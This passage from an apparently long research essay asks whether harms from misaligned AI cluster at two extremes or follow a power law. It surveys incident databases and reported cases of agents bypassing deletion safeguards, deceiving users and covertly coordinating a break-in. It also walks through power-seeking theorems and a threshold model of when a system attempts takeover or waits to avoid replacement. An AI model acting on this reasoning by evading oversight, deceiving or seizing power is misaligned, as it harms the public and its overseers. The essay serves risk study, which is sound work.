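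This is partly because the incident record depends on the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that journalists favour incidents that are novel, emotive or deadly, and so tend to miss technical ones. This bias would distort a severity distribution even if every report were accurate. Suppose the chance that an incident makes the news doubles with each tenfold rise in harm. Large incidents will then be over-represented, and a power law fitted to the reports will have an exponent α about 0.3 too low, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

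Reports also leave out the information needed to recognise misalignment. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public data exclude details such as an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If an agent deletes a customer's database, a news story seldom shows whether the agent misunderstood the request or found that deletion was the quickest way to finish. The number of recorded misalignment incidents therefore ranges from about ten, if all such cases are attributed to lack of capability, to about three hundred, if they are all attributed to misalignment. This gives some support to the explanation that the contrast comes from how people classify cases, since the classification rule matters more than anything else in the data.

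Larger collections don't solve these problems. The OECD lists about 14,800 AI incidents and hazards, but its severity label only separates the incidents from the hazards. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches hundreds of millions of records in several languages, mostly news articles, so its coverage reflects what the news media choose to report.

### Ratings and sizes

The tracker rates severity from negligible to catastrophic. In the June data, each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm of ten kinds, such as physical or financial. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that malicious actors account for a growing share of the incidents that cause moderate or severe harm of several kinds. This is the closest thing to a published comparison of severity between the two domains, but it is inconclusive. The Initiative also reports that malicious actors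 account for a growing share of all incidents, with 57% of those from 2025 against 35% of the whole dataset. Their share of the serious incidents could have risen for that reason alone, without the typical case of misuse getting worse.

Giudici and colleagues compare kinds of harm rather than domains. They start from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to study inequality. The curve shows the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. The Gini index measures how far the curve is from equality. A *Lorenz zonoid* extends the curve to several quantities at once by plotting every possible group's share of the population against its share of each quantity. In this study, the five severity levels replace the people, and the quantities are the numbers of incidents at each level for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

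The index is high when nearly all incidents have the same rating, whichever rating that is. Environmental harm ranks first, with 0.461. If every incident had the same rating for all three types of environmental harm, the formula would give 0.462, whether that rating was negligible or catastrophic. Here the common rating is negligible. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident is rated higher for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, but they suggest that the top-ranked harms may deserve closer examination. For environmental harm, a high index is no reason to look more closely. A second score in the same paper, which uses the order of the levels, ranks environmental harm last.

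An inequality index would be more useful if the data contained actual sizes. For a power law with α above 2, the Gini index of the losses is 1/(2α - 3). The index is 0.56 at α = 2.4, the exponent for terrorism, and approaches 1 as α falls to 2.

Severity ratings can't replace sizes, because a power law describes ratios, and nobody can say whether a 4 is ten times or a thousand times as bad as a 3. Defining the levels helps a little. For example, level 1 on a scale that MIT FutureTech gave to experts covers financial losses below $10,000. With a range like this for every level, a statistician could fit a curve to the number of incidents in each.

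The top level would still be a problem because it has no upper limit. Ten of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 5 for direct financial harm, and 1,166 have a rating of 1. If all ten caused losses just large enough for a 5, their ratings would be the same as if one of those losses were a thousand times larger, but the total loss would be about a hundred times greater in the second case. Human extinction would also get a 5 for physical harm. So the ratings can't show whether the tail of the distribution continues, stops or has a second peak.

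### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for misalignment directly by searching the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. They wanted to find *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and behaviour that might lead to it. From more than 183,000 transcripts they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts about scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though growing use of AI agents might. Some coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and important files were lost, but none of the incidents was catastrophic.

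The same group runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which continues the count. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that it had recorded 1,664 incidents in 2026 by late August, including 158 in June and 306 in July. June must have been unusually quiet, since the other months of the year averaged about 200 or more, and this partly explains the near doubling that news coverage stressed. Most of the harm was slight. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes one case in which a personal agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. It apologised afterwards but couldn't put the stranger back.

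METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a smaller and more detailed collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR grades them by *overreach*, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and by deception. In 25 cases the agent did some of both. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from the logs.

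The most serious cases came in the summer of 2026. According to Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents worked together in secret in July to break into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and software, and set up their own message board to coordinate. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported what it called a serious incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a hacking campaign against real people during a cybersecurity test.

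These cases show that harm from misaligned systems can vary in size, from a lost place in a gym class to break-ins at several companies. They also count against a simple version of the all-or-nothing picture in which such systems do nothing noticeable until they can take over. In Levin's forecast, however, the middle range begins when 1% of humanity dies, which is about 80 million people. Every case on record falls far below that threshold and belongs to the lower peak.

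How hard a system is to stop may be a better measure than how much damage it does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates scenarios separately by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). METR's grades are closer to persistence, because they depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the all-or-nothing picture, systems become steadily harder to stop, but the damage stays small until nobody can stop them, and then it jumps. If that is right, a record of near misses will be much more informative than a record of losses, which will look reassuring until the end.

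Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside investigators who read the agents' transcripts at OpenAI, seems to reason this way. In a passage reproduced in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, she writes that the Hugging Face breach "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though it did only a tiny fraction of the damage a takeover would. Her figure is an informed impression, because there is no agreed scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. METR is more cautious about the incidents in its collection. It says that some approached the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's control, but that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down appears well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

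METR relies mostly on what companies choose to report, and it can't rule out much more severe incidents that the companies kept quiet about or didn't notice. It can also be unclear where one incident ends and the next begins, which Zhang and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of incident databases. The Hugging Face breach could be counted as one event involving 700 agents or as many small ones. Splitting it up would remove a large event from the tail and add many small events.

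### Misuse or misalignment?

The Hugging Face breach is also hard to classify. People had built agents that could hack, and the agents hacked a target that nobody had chosen for them. This is misalignment under the definitions used here, because neither OpenAI nor any user intended it. If a criminal had given the same agents the same target, it would have been misuse, though the breach might have looked the same to the victim.

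Richard Ngo bases his objection to the whole distinction on this kind of resemblance. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* he argues that misusing an AI agent will increasingly mean telling it to do something harmful on its own. After that, events look much the same as if the agent had chosen the harmful goal itself. The technical defences also overlap. Detecting a system that will later turn on its users is much like detecting an attacker's backdoor, since in both cases an unusual input triggers a drastic change in behaviour. He concludes that researchers usually don't need to know whether humans or AIs are in charge of a group trying to seize power.

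Merging the two categories, as Ngo proposes, would help incident records because the language model that classifies incidents would no longer have to guess at intent from a news story, as it often does now. Ngo also observes that a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces. This suggests that a system's access to money, weapons and other computers, which none of the databases described above rates, might predict the severity of an incident better than intent does.

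But merging the categories would make it impossible to find out whether intent affects severity. If misaligned agents lack the self-interest that restrains most criminals, two incidents that begin identically could have very different chances of getting worse, and a merged record would average those chances. The two kinds of incident may also cluster differently, because criminals have different plans, while copies of one model share the same flaws and may fail together.

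Ngo is mainly concerned with prevention, where the overlap matters more, so both points can be true. A good incident record would list who chose the goal, who could have stopped the system and what the system could access, so that people could group the cases as they liked.

### Zero total losses

None of the 314 incidents under system safety was a total loss. If each had probability p of being one, the chance of seeing none at all would be

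(1 - p)^314.

This falls to 5% when p = 0.0095, so the actuary can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 1% per incident. The same method gives an upper bound of 0.5% for the 567 incidents under malicious actors, but neither figure is very informative.

The bound depends on which incidents are relevant. If only ten of the 314 involve misalignment, it rises to 26%. Using the Observatory's 1,664 incidents lowers it to 0.18%, but incidents of that kind are common, so even a low bound per incident can allow an intolerable risk per year. At the July rate of 306 incidents a month, a 0.18% probability of total loss per incident would mean a total loss about every two months.

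The bound also applies only to systems like those in the record, which include warehouse machinery and chatbots that could not have seized anything. It assumes that a total loss would have shown up in the data, although no one would compile a dataset after a takeover. And a system that behaved well until it had a good chance of taking over would add no incidents to the record beforehand.

The lack of later datasets isn't a problem for medium-sized disasters. If a misaligned system had killed a million people, the incident would certainly be in the database. The empty middle is therefore a real observation, and it might seem to support the all-or-nothing picture. But a power law predicts an empty middle as well. Suppose, generously, that each of the 314 incidents had killed at least one person, and that deaths followed a power law with α = 2. The expected number of incidents with more than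 80 million deaths would be

314 / 80,000,000 ≈ 0.000004.

The incident record contains many small failures and none in the size range where a two-peaked distribution and a smoothly declining one differ. Both distributions predict this. The gap would be evidence for two peaks only if the record were long enough for a smoothly declining distribution to have produced failures in that range, and the record is far too short for that.

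Recording more incidents of the same kind would add little unless researchers also know how much people use the systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of reports depends on the rate of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and the chance that somebody reports the harm. A rise in any of the three looks the same in a database. The paper makes an exception for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and also has records of the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. No equivalent measure of use exists for coding agents. A car can also kill only a limited number of people at once, so even excellent data on cars would reveal little about systems without such a limit.

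An AI takeover belongs in the category that Abraham and colleagues call "no evidenced occurrence", which covers harms that have never happened. They warn against reading this category as proof of safety.

### Dragon kings

Statisticians can, in principle, look for a second peak. Didier Sornette, who with Thomas Maillart found the heavy tail in data breaches, uses the term *dragon king* for an event too large to fit the power law that the rest follow. His usual example is Paris, which is much larger than the sizes of other French cities would predict. He proposes that an additional mechanism produces such events. In the all-or-nothing picture, an AI takeover would be a dragon king, while ordinary failures would follow the power law.

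One test uses the gap between the largest event and the second largest. Under a power law, the chance that the largest is at least g times the size of the second is

g^(-(α-1)),

however many events there are. With α = 2, a tenfold gap occurs by luck one time in ten and a hundredfold gap one time in a hundred. In the terrorism record, the 9/11 attack on New York killed about 5.5 times as many people as the next deadliest attack. With α = 2.4 the chance of a gap that large is about 9%, which is too high to call the attack a dragon king. This agrees with Clauset and Woodard's conclusion that it wasn't an outlier.

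In practice α is unknown, and the test that Sornette developed with Vladilen Pisarenko allows for this by comparing the top gap with the gaps further down. Let x_1 be the largest event, x_2 the second largest, and so on down to x_n, with the cutoff x_min taking the place of x_(n+1). Define

z_k = k × ln(x_k / x_(k+1)).

Under a power law, all n of these values are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. If z_1 is t times the average of the others, the chance of a ratio at least that large is

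(1 + t/(n-1))^(-(n-1)).

The chance is about 11% with 20 events, a largest event ten times the second, and an average of 1 for the other values (typical for α = 2). With five events it rises to 16%, because five events give so little information about α.

None of this works for misalignment yet. The test needs a measured size for each event, but the tracker gives only severity ratings. It also needs enough large events to estimate the tail. The tracker has perhaps ten relevant incidents, and the Observatory's larger collection consists mostly of events with little harm. Most importantly, statisticians can detect a dragon king only after it has happened, and only if they survive it. The absence of one so far doesn't show that the mechanism that would produce it is absent.

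### The insurers' view

Some insurers doubt that the usual methods will work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, co-written by people from several insurance companies, tries to deal with the missing denominator by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. It combines several sources and checks how much the result changes when any one or two of them are left out. This ratio can show whether AI incidents are becoming more or less frequent per unit of use, but it doesn't measure their severity.

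The paper finds signs that the tail of incident severity is thickening. The worst incidents appear to be getting worse, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. The paper's explanation is that AI agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, so people trust them with more important work before the agents are ready for it.

This is plausible, but a rise in the largest recorded loss is weak evidence of a heavier tail. The largest event in a sample tends to grow as the sample does, even if the distribution never changes. Under a power law, it grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/(α-1)), where n is the number of events. The paper reports that business spending on the most advanced AI rose by more than 300% in 2025, so it more than quadrupled. If the number of incidents also quadrupled, the largest loss would typically become four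 times as big with α = 2, and 6.5 times as big with α = 1.74, the figure Henderson and colleagues found for cyber insurance claims. Showing that the tail has become heavier would require estimating α separately for each period, using the sizes of many losses from each.

The argument that past losses are a poor guide to future ones is stronger. According to the paper, the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an insurer that sets its prices using two-year-old claims is covering agents that can handle tasks about 64 times as long as the agents behind those claims could. Fire insurers can rely on old records because buildings burn in much the same way from one decade to the next. For AI agents, the paper recommends performance tests in place of some of the missing loss data. It regards loss of control as a risk that would need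 special institutions and government support.

It also warns that losses can arrive together. More than 80% of deployments depend on three providers of AI models, so a single defect could affect many of an insurer's customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about 10 claims a year and hardly ever more than 25. If all the customers instead use one model, with a 1% chance each year of a defect that harms all of them, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is the same, but the distribution of yearly losses now has two peaks. No agent in this example has a goal, so two peaks can come from shared dependence on one system as well as from a system that seeks power.

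## Theorems and arguments about idealized optimizers

Most arguments for two peaks in misalignment start from goals, although two peaks can also appear without any agent having a goal, as they do when a thousand customers rely on one AI model. According to these arguments, an agent that pursued its goal as effectively as possible would act in much the same way for nearly every goal.

### Why almost any goal might call for power

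Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. A robot that fetches coffee and a program that proves theorems both have a reason to stay switched on, since neither can finish its job otherwise. They also have reasons to gather information, acquire money and computers, and stop people from changing their goals. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many, perhaps all, of these intermediate goals are forms of power.

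The original argument was informal, and sceptics suspected its proponents of attributing human ambitions to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. Reward t steps away counts for γ^t as much as reward now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. An optimal agent follows the plan with the highest expected total discounted reward.

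The power of a state, in their definition, is how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many things it might want. Let R(s) be the reward of state s, and V*(s) the largest total that an agent starting in s can expect. Then

power(s) = ((1 - γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) - R(s)],

where the average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward that the agent gets merely for being where it is, and the factor in front converts a total into a reward per step.

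An agent at a fork can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two spots, A and B, where it can stay at either spot or move between them. Each of the three states (off, A and B) has a random reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that is off collects the same reward R at every step, so V* is R/(1 - γ) and the formula returns R, which averages 1/2. An agent at A can spend every later step at whichever spot is better, so it gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. The agent therefore has more power in the room than when it is off.

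A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, so it heads for the state with the highest reward. That state is "off" for one-third of reward functions and in the room for the other two-thirds. With 99 spots in the room, the share favoring the room would be 99%. An agent with no patience (γ = 0) looks only at the next step, so it compares "off" with the first spot in the room, and half of reward functions favor each.

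The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly random. Any three different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and in four of them the patient agent enters the room. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for cases where one branch contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling some states turns everything the agent could do in the smaller branch into something it could do in the larger. Given some conditions on how the branches connect, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a dead end in such models, so very patient agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to keep away from the ghosts, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

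### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems cover optimal agents that can observe all of a finite environment, but trained AI systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their environment.

Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extended the results to a class of agents that act less than optimally. *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, extended them to agents that learn their own goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites both extensions as support for the view that many goals give an AI system a reason to seek power. Tarsney is more reserved,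 pointing out that the theorems in this tradition still assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or was trained to, and make substantial assumptions about its environment.

An optimal agent doesn't always seek power, either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The state with more power offers an extra destination, but going through it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the other two. That route is therefore optimal for only a third of reward functions.

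These models also contain only one agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else. The word "most" in their theorem refers to a count that weights all rearrangements equally, but some are much more likely than others because developers try to choose good rewards.

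### From power-seeking to two peaks

Even if misaligned AI systems do tend to seek power, that tendency doesn't determine how much harm they do, because the power they gain could be anything from a secretly rented server to control of an army. If systems took more power whenever they saw a chance, people would catch different systems at different stages, and the resulting harms would vary just as widely. The all-or-nothing picture needs three further premises: that a misaligned system waits until it expects to win, that winning gives it total control, and that failed attempts do little harm.

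Ngo and colleagues argue that a system that knows it is in training, and whose goals reach beyond the training period, does best by earning high reward during training. Its developers will then trust it enough to deploy it, and training will do little to alter its goals. A misaligned system with only short-range goals pursues them immediately, and training corrects it. On this account, the misaligned systems that remain after training are those with long-range goals, which behave well until they predict that people can no longer stop them.

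They also argue that if the system won, it would leave people with little power. Many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, and the system would have a reason to leave people none because they would use whatever they kept to disable it. Tarsney points out that power isn't always zero-sum. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But he accepts that power at least partly involves rivalry among agents who want different things and won't defer to one another.

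The premise about failed attempts is the easiest to overlook. A failed attempt hurts hardly anyone if developers notice the plot and switch the system off, but it could do enormous harm if the system has to fight and loses.

### A threshold model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these premises work together. A misaligned system can either comply or try to take over. Success is worth 1 to it, failure is worth 0, and continued compliance is worth c, which is between 0 and 1. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is p, so the system tries to take over when p exceeds c. If p starts near 0 and rises slowly as the system becomes more capable and people give it more responsibility, the system makes its attempt almost as soon as p passes c. The attempt therefore succeeds with a probability of about c.

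At c = 0.9, nine attempts in ten end in total loss. At c = 0.1, nine in ten fail. A system that is nearly content with its situation waits until it is almost sure to win, while one with little to lose tries early and usually gets caught. (Nothing in this arithmetic is specific to AI, and a human plotter would face the same threshold.)

Making compliance more attractive can therefore raise or lower the risk of takeover. Suppose good security keeps p from ever rising above 0.6. A system with c = 0.9 then never attempts a takeover, and one with c = 0.1 makes an attempt that usually fails. The most dangerous value of c is just below 0.6, where the system makes an attempt that succeeds more often than not. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.5 would make a takeover five times as likely, but raising it to 0.7 would prevent one.

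The model has two peaks at any value of c as long as failed attempts are harmless. Suppose instead that one failed attempt in ten kills between 1% and 99% of humanity, and that every successful attempt kills everyone. Out of 100 attempts at c = 0.9, 90 kill everyone and one kills between 1% and 99%, so an attempt that kills at least 1% of people has a 90 in 91 chance, or 99%, of killing everyone. At c = 0.1, ten attempts kill everyone and nine kill between 1% and 99%, so the chance is only 53%. Levin's forecast implies a 78% chance, which would correspond to c = 0.26.

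A successful takeover might not kill everyone. Greenblatt estimates that only a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. With his estimates, the model's distribution of harm still has two peaks if harm means loss of control, but if it means deaths, the model also gives substantial probability to outcomes between the extremes. Anyone who calls misalignment all-or-nothing should therefore say which harm they mean.

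### Which changes fill the middle

The rule that the system acts when p exceeds c describes an agent that compares acting now with complying for ever. An agent that looked further ahead would notice that its chances were improving, and might wait longer. Suppose that compliance has no value in itself, that the chance of failure shrinks at a rate g per year, and that developers replace the system at a rate r per year. A plan to act after t years is then worth

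e^(-rt) × (1 - e^(-gt)),

which is largest when p has reached g/(g + r). With g = 0.2, a system that expects to stay in service for 45 years on average waits until p = 0.9. One that expects to last about seven months acts at p = 0.1. Frequent replacement thus provokes early attempts that mostly fail, unless the system expects its successor to share its goals. But patience only moves probability from one peak to the other.

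Mistakes about p have the same effect. A system with c = 0.9 that overrates its chances by 0.3 will act when its true chance is 0.6, so it fails four times in ten instead of once in ten. With many systems, the most overconfident one acts first. If 100 systems with c = 0.9 make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest overestimate will typically be about 0.25, and the first attempt will come when the true chance is about 0.65. This helps the defenders, but it doesn't create medium-sized harm unless the failed attempts themselves do damage.

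Bounded goals can lead to harms of intermediate size. The system in the earlier example borrowed extra servers, worth 3 units with a 10% risk of shutdown, unless its chance of seizing every data centre on Earth was above 0.27%. If it has no use for more than 3 units, a full seizure is also worth 3, and it prefers borrowing until its chance of a full seizure exceeds 90%. Systems with bounded goals would take roughly what they needed, and if their needs varied, the harm they caused would vary too.

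An unbounded goal can have the same effect if the risk of getting caught rises quickly enough with the size of the theft. Suppose that each extra server a system takes lowers its chance of escaping notice by 1%. Taking x servers is then worth x × 0.99^x, which is largest at about 100 servers. If each server lowers the chance by only 0.1%, the best number to take is about 1,000. Systems under different degrees of monitoring would therefore steal different amounts. The all-or-nothing result returns if the risk rises slowly. If the chance of success is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of servers taken, taking more is always worth more, so the system tries to take everything.

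A defender of the all-or-nothing picture could reply that a system could use a hundred stolen servers to steal the next thousand, so it would not stay for long between taking nothing and taking everything. This is a fair point if nobody notices the system between thefts, but it is weaker if each theft gives people another chance to find out.

Having several agents can make a warning before a successful takeover more likely. Suppose that nine systems, with c = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, face the same rising p. The system with the least to lose acts first and probably fails. On average, 2.7 attempts fail before one succeeds, even if nobody learns anything from the failures. A lone system with c = 0.9 gives a warning, in the form of a failed attempt, only one time in ten. Failed attempts produce mid-sized harms only if they do real damage, but rivalry can produce such harms directly. If several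 AI systems hold one another in check, a successful one might take over an industry or a region rather than the whole world.

However, that requires systems with different goals. A million copies of one AI model would share the same c and might all act at the same moment, so they would be better treated as a single agent in that case. The theoretical model also assumes that a system weighs its options consistently, which real systems may not do.

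### Does instrumental convergence predict anything?

Tarsney tries to work out which parts of the idea of instrumental convergence are true. He replaces the Markov decision process with a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes, and he assumes an agent that maximises its expected utility. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes. If one option widens that range in every direction, any agent that cares which outcome occurs will prefer that option and accept at least a small risk to get it.

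But many options can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first option, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second option, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4. So neither option confers more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose.

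This difficulty disappears when power is absolute. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome it likes with certainty, so no agent of this kind could do better with anything else. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more predictive if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If they face many strong rivals, as people do now, it may predict relatively little.

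His result has an implication for the severity of misalignment that he doesn't discuss. The theory's firmest predictions are about bids for total control, and it often yields no prediction about modest gains in power. A severity distribution derived from it will therefore tend to peak at the most severe outcomes and show nothing below them. The lack of moderate outcomes may then come from the limits of the theory and not from how AI systems behave, much as the hypothesis about method would predict.

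Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would gamble on a small chance of success when failure would leave it worse off. The threshold model gives a rough answer if c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The share of agents willing to act then equals p, so a tenth of them would gamble at p = 0.1. But this assumes that failure is the worst thing that can happen to an agent. If the agent is instead equally likely to value failure at anything from 0 to 1, the share rises to (1 + p)/2, or 55% at p = 0.1. So even under extreme ignorance about an agent's goals, the share depends heavily on what happens to the agent when it fails.

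Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes what the case for catastrophe requires. An agent may find power useful without pursuing it, and may pursue some power without going so far as to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want to earn some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks to rule the world. If the ambitions of AI systems varied in this way, the frequency of the harms they caused would fall as severity rose, with no second peak.

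He also objects to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. Suppose developers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. In the fork example, a Dreamland of twenty states would contain the best state 20 times in 22, so most reward functions would now send a patient agent there. If Turner and colleagues accept this conclusion, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make such agents safe. They could instead reply that a clever agent would treat the twenty states as a single state, but then the number of states in a branch was never good evidence about what an agent would do.

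Thorstad's other main objection concerns the rearranged reward functions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at -100. Swapping the numbers gives a reward function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They acknowledge that designers aim for good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

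The best reply on Tarsney's behalf is that his result about absolute power doesn't depend on counting rearrangements. Absolute power would make someone more effective whether they wanted to help old ladies or rob them. Neither Dreamland nor the swapped values affect that argument, and Thorstad doesn't address it. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

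Thorstad's best reply is that gaining absolute power requires harming other people, and an agent that cared about them even moderately would count that harm as a loss, as he does in his bank example. Tarsney allows for agents that dislike seeking power, but argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. Thorstad could answer that we know quite a lot about the preferences of AI systems, because developers train them on human writing and correct their behaviour.

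As an example, he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it wouldn't, for the right reasons. This is weak evidence, because it only shows that the model knows what people consider wrong. A model can know that and still do wrong, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face probably did. Ngo and colleagues point out that training doesn't select goals according to whether people wanted them.

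The disagreement is thus more about how much concern for people training instils, and whether that concern would outweigh the gains from a takeover, than about the theorems. If Thorstad is right, the upper peak is lower than many people fear, but it would disappear only if no sufficiently powerful system had sufficiently bad goals.

### Heavy tails in models of misalignment

Two formal results don't fit the usual contrast, because in both a heavy tail appears on the misalignment side. One concerns a common way of training language models. People compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to score answers as people would, then train the first to produce answers with high scores. The score equals V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is an error. To keep the model from exploiting the errors, developers penalise it for drifting from the original model. They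 measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible answers, where P is the trained model's probability of giving an answer and Q is the original model's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty may fail if the errors have a heavy tail. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) Suppose that the original model's answers score above t with probability t^(-2), and that the very high scores come from errors. The trained model could match the original except for giving an answer that scores above t a fraction 10/t of the time. This raises its average score by about 20 points for any large t. At t = 1,000, 1% of its answers are of this kind and the KL divergence is about 0.08. At t = 100,000, the share falls to 0.01% and the divergence to about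 0.001. Increasing t can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small while preserving the gain in score, even though the answers are on average no better than before.

If scores above t instead had probability e^(-t), a light tail, the same trick would require a divergence of about 10 however large t was. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty improves the answers without limit. So the tail of the error can determine whether more optimization leads to very good answers or to no improvement.

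"Catastrophic" here means only that the trained model is no more useful than the original. The theorem doesn't imply that the high-scoring answers do any damage. If they did, the model would behave normally nearly all the time and very occasionally do something extreme, which is quite unlike a slow build-up to a takeover.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available scoring models, partly by scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 answers from a chatbot. The scores mostly appeared to have light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but a chatbot that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a divergence of about 13. So this kind of failure seems unlikely with those scoring models. But the errors are probably not independent of quality, and future rewards might have heavier tails. Financial returns have heavy tails, so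 an AI system that trades stocks for a reward based on profit could face the problem.

The other result comes from *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), which combines a threshold with a heavy tail. A quantity a, which might stand for a system's computing power or the intensity of an attack on it, fluctuates at random. The system stays in a safe state, with zero loss, while a is below a critical value a_c. Above a_c, the system moves to a different state and the loss can be very large.

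Perrier allows for two versions of what happens above the threshold. In one, the loss is proportional to (a - a_c)^(-k), so it grows without bound as a approaches the threshold from above. The loss exceeds y only if a lands within a distance of the threshold proportional to y^(-1/k), and the probability of that is also roughly proportional to y^(-1/k). This is a power law with a tail exponent of α = 1 + 1/k. Oddly, it implies that barely crossing the threshold is worse than going far beyond it.

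In the other version, the loss is proportional to (a - a_c)^k, so a large loss requires a to be far above the threshold, and the tail of the loss depends on the tail of a. If a has an exponential tail and k = 1, so does the loss, which is therefore not heavy-tailed. With k = 2, the tail is heavy but doesn't follow a power law. Perrier's proof mixes the two versions. It assumes that the distance above the threshold shrinks to zero as losses grow, but then uses a formula in which that distance increases. The heavy tail therefore comes from the assumptions about a and k, not from the existence of a threshold.

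The model is still useful as an example of a tipping point that doesn't produce two peaks. With k = 1 in the exploding version, α is 2, so once a system has crossed the threshold, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, as in the usual picture of misuse. A tipping point separates harmless cases from harmful ones, but it produces a second peak only if the harmful cases cluster near total loss.

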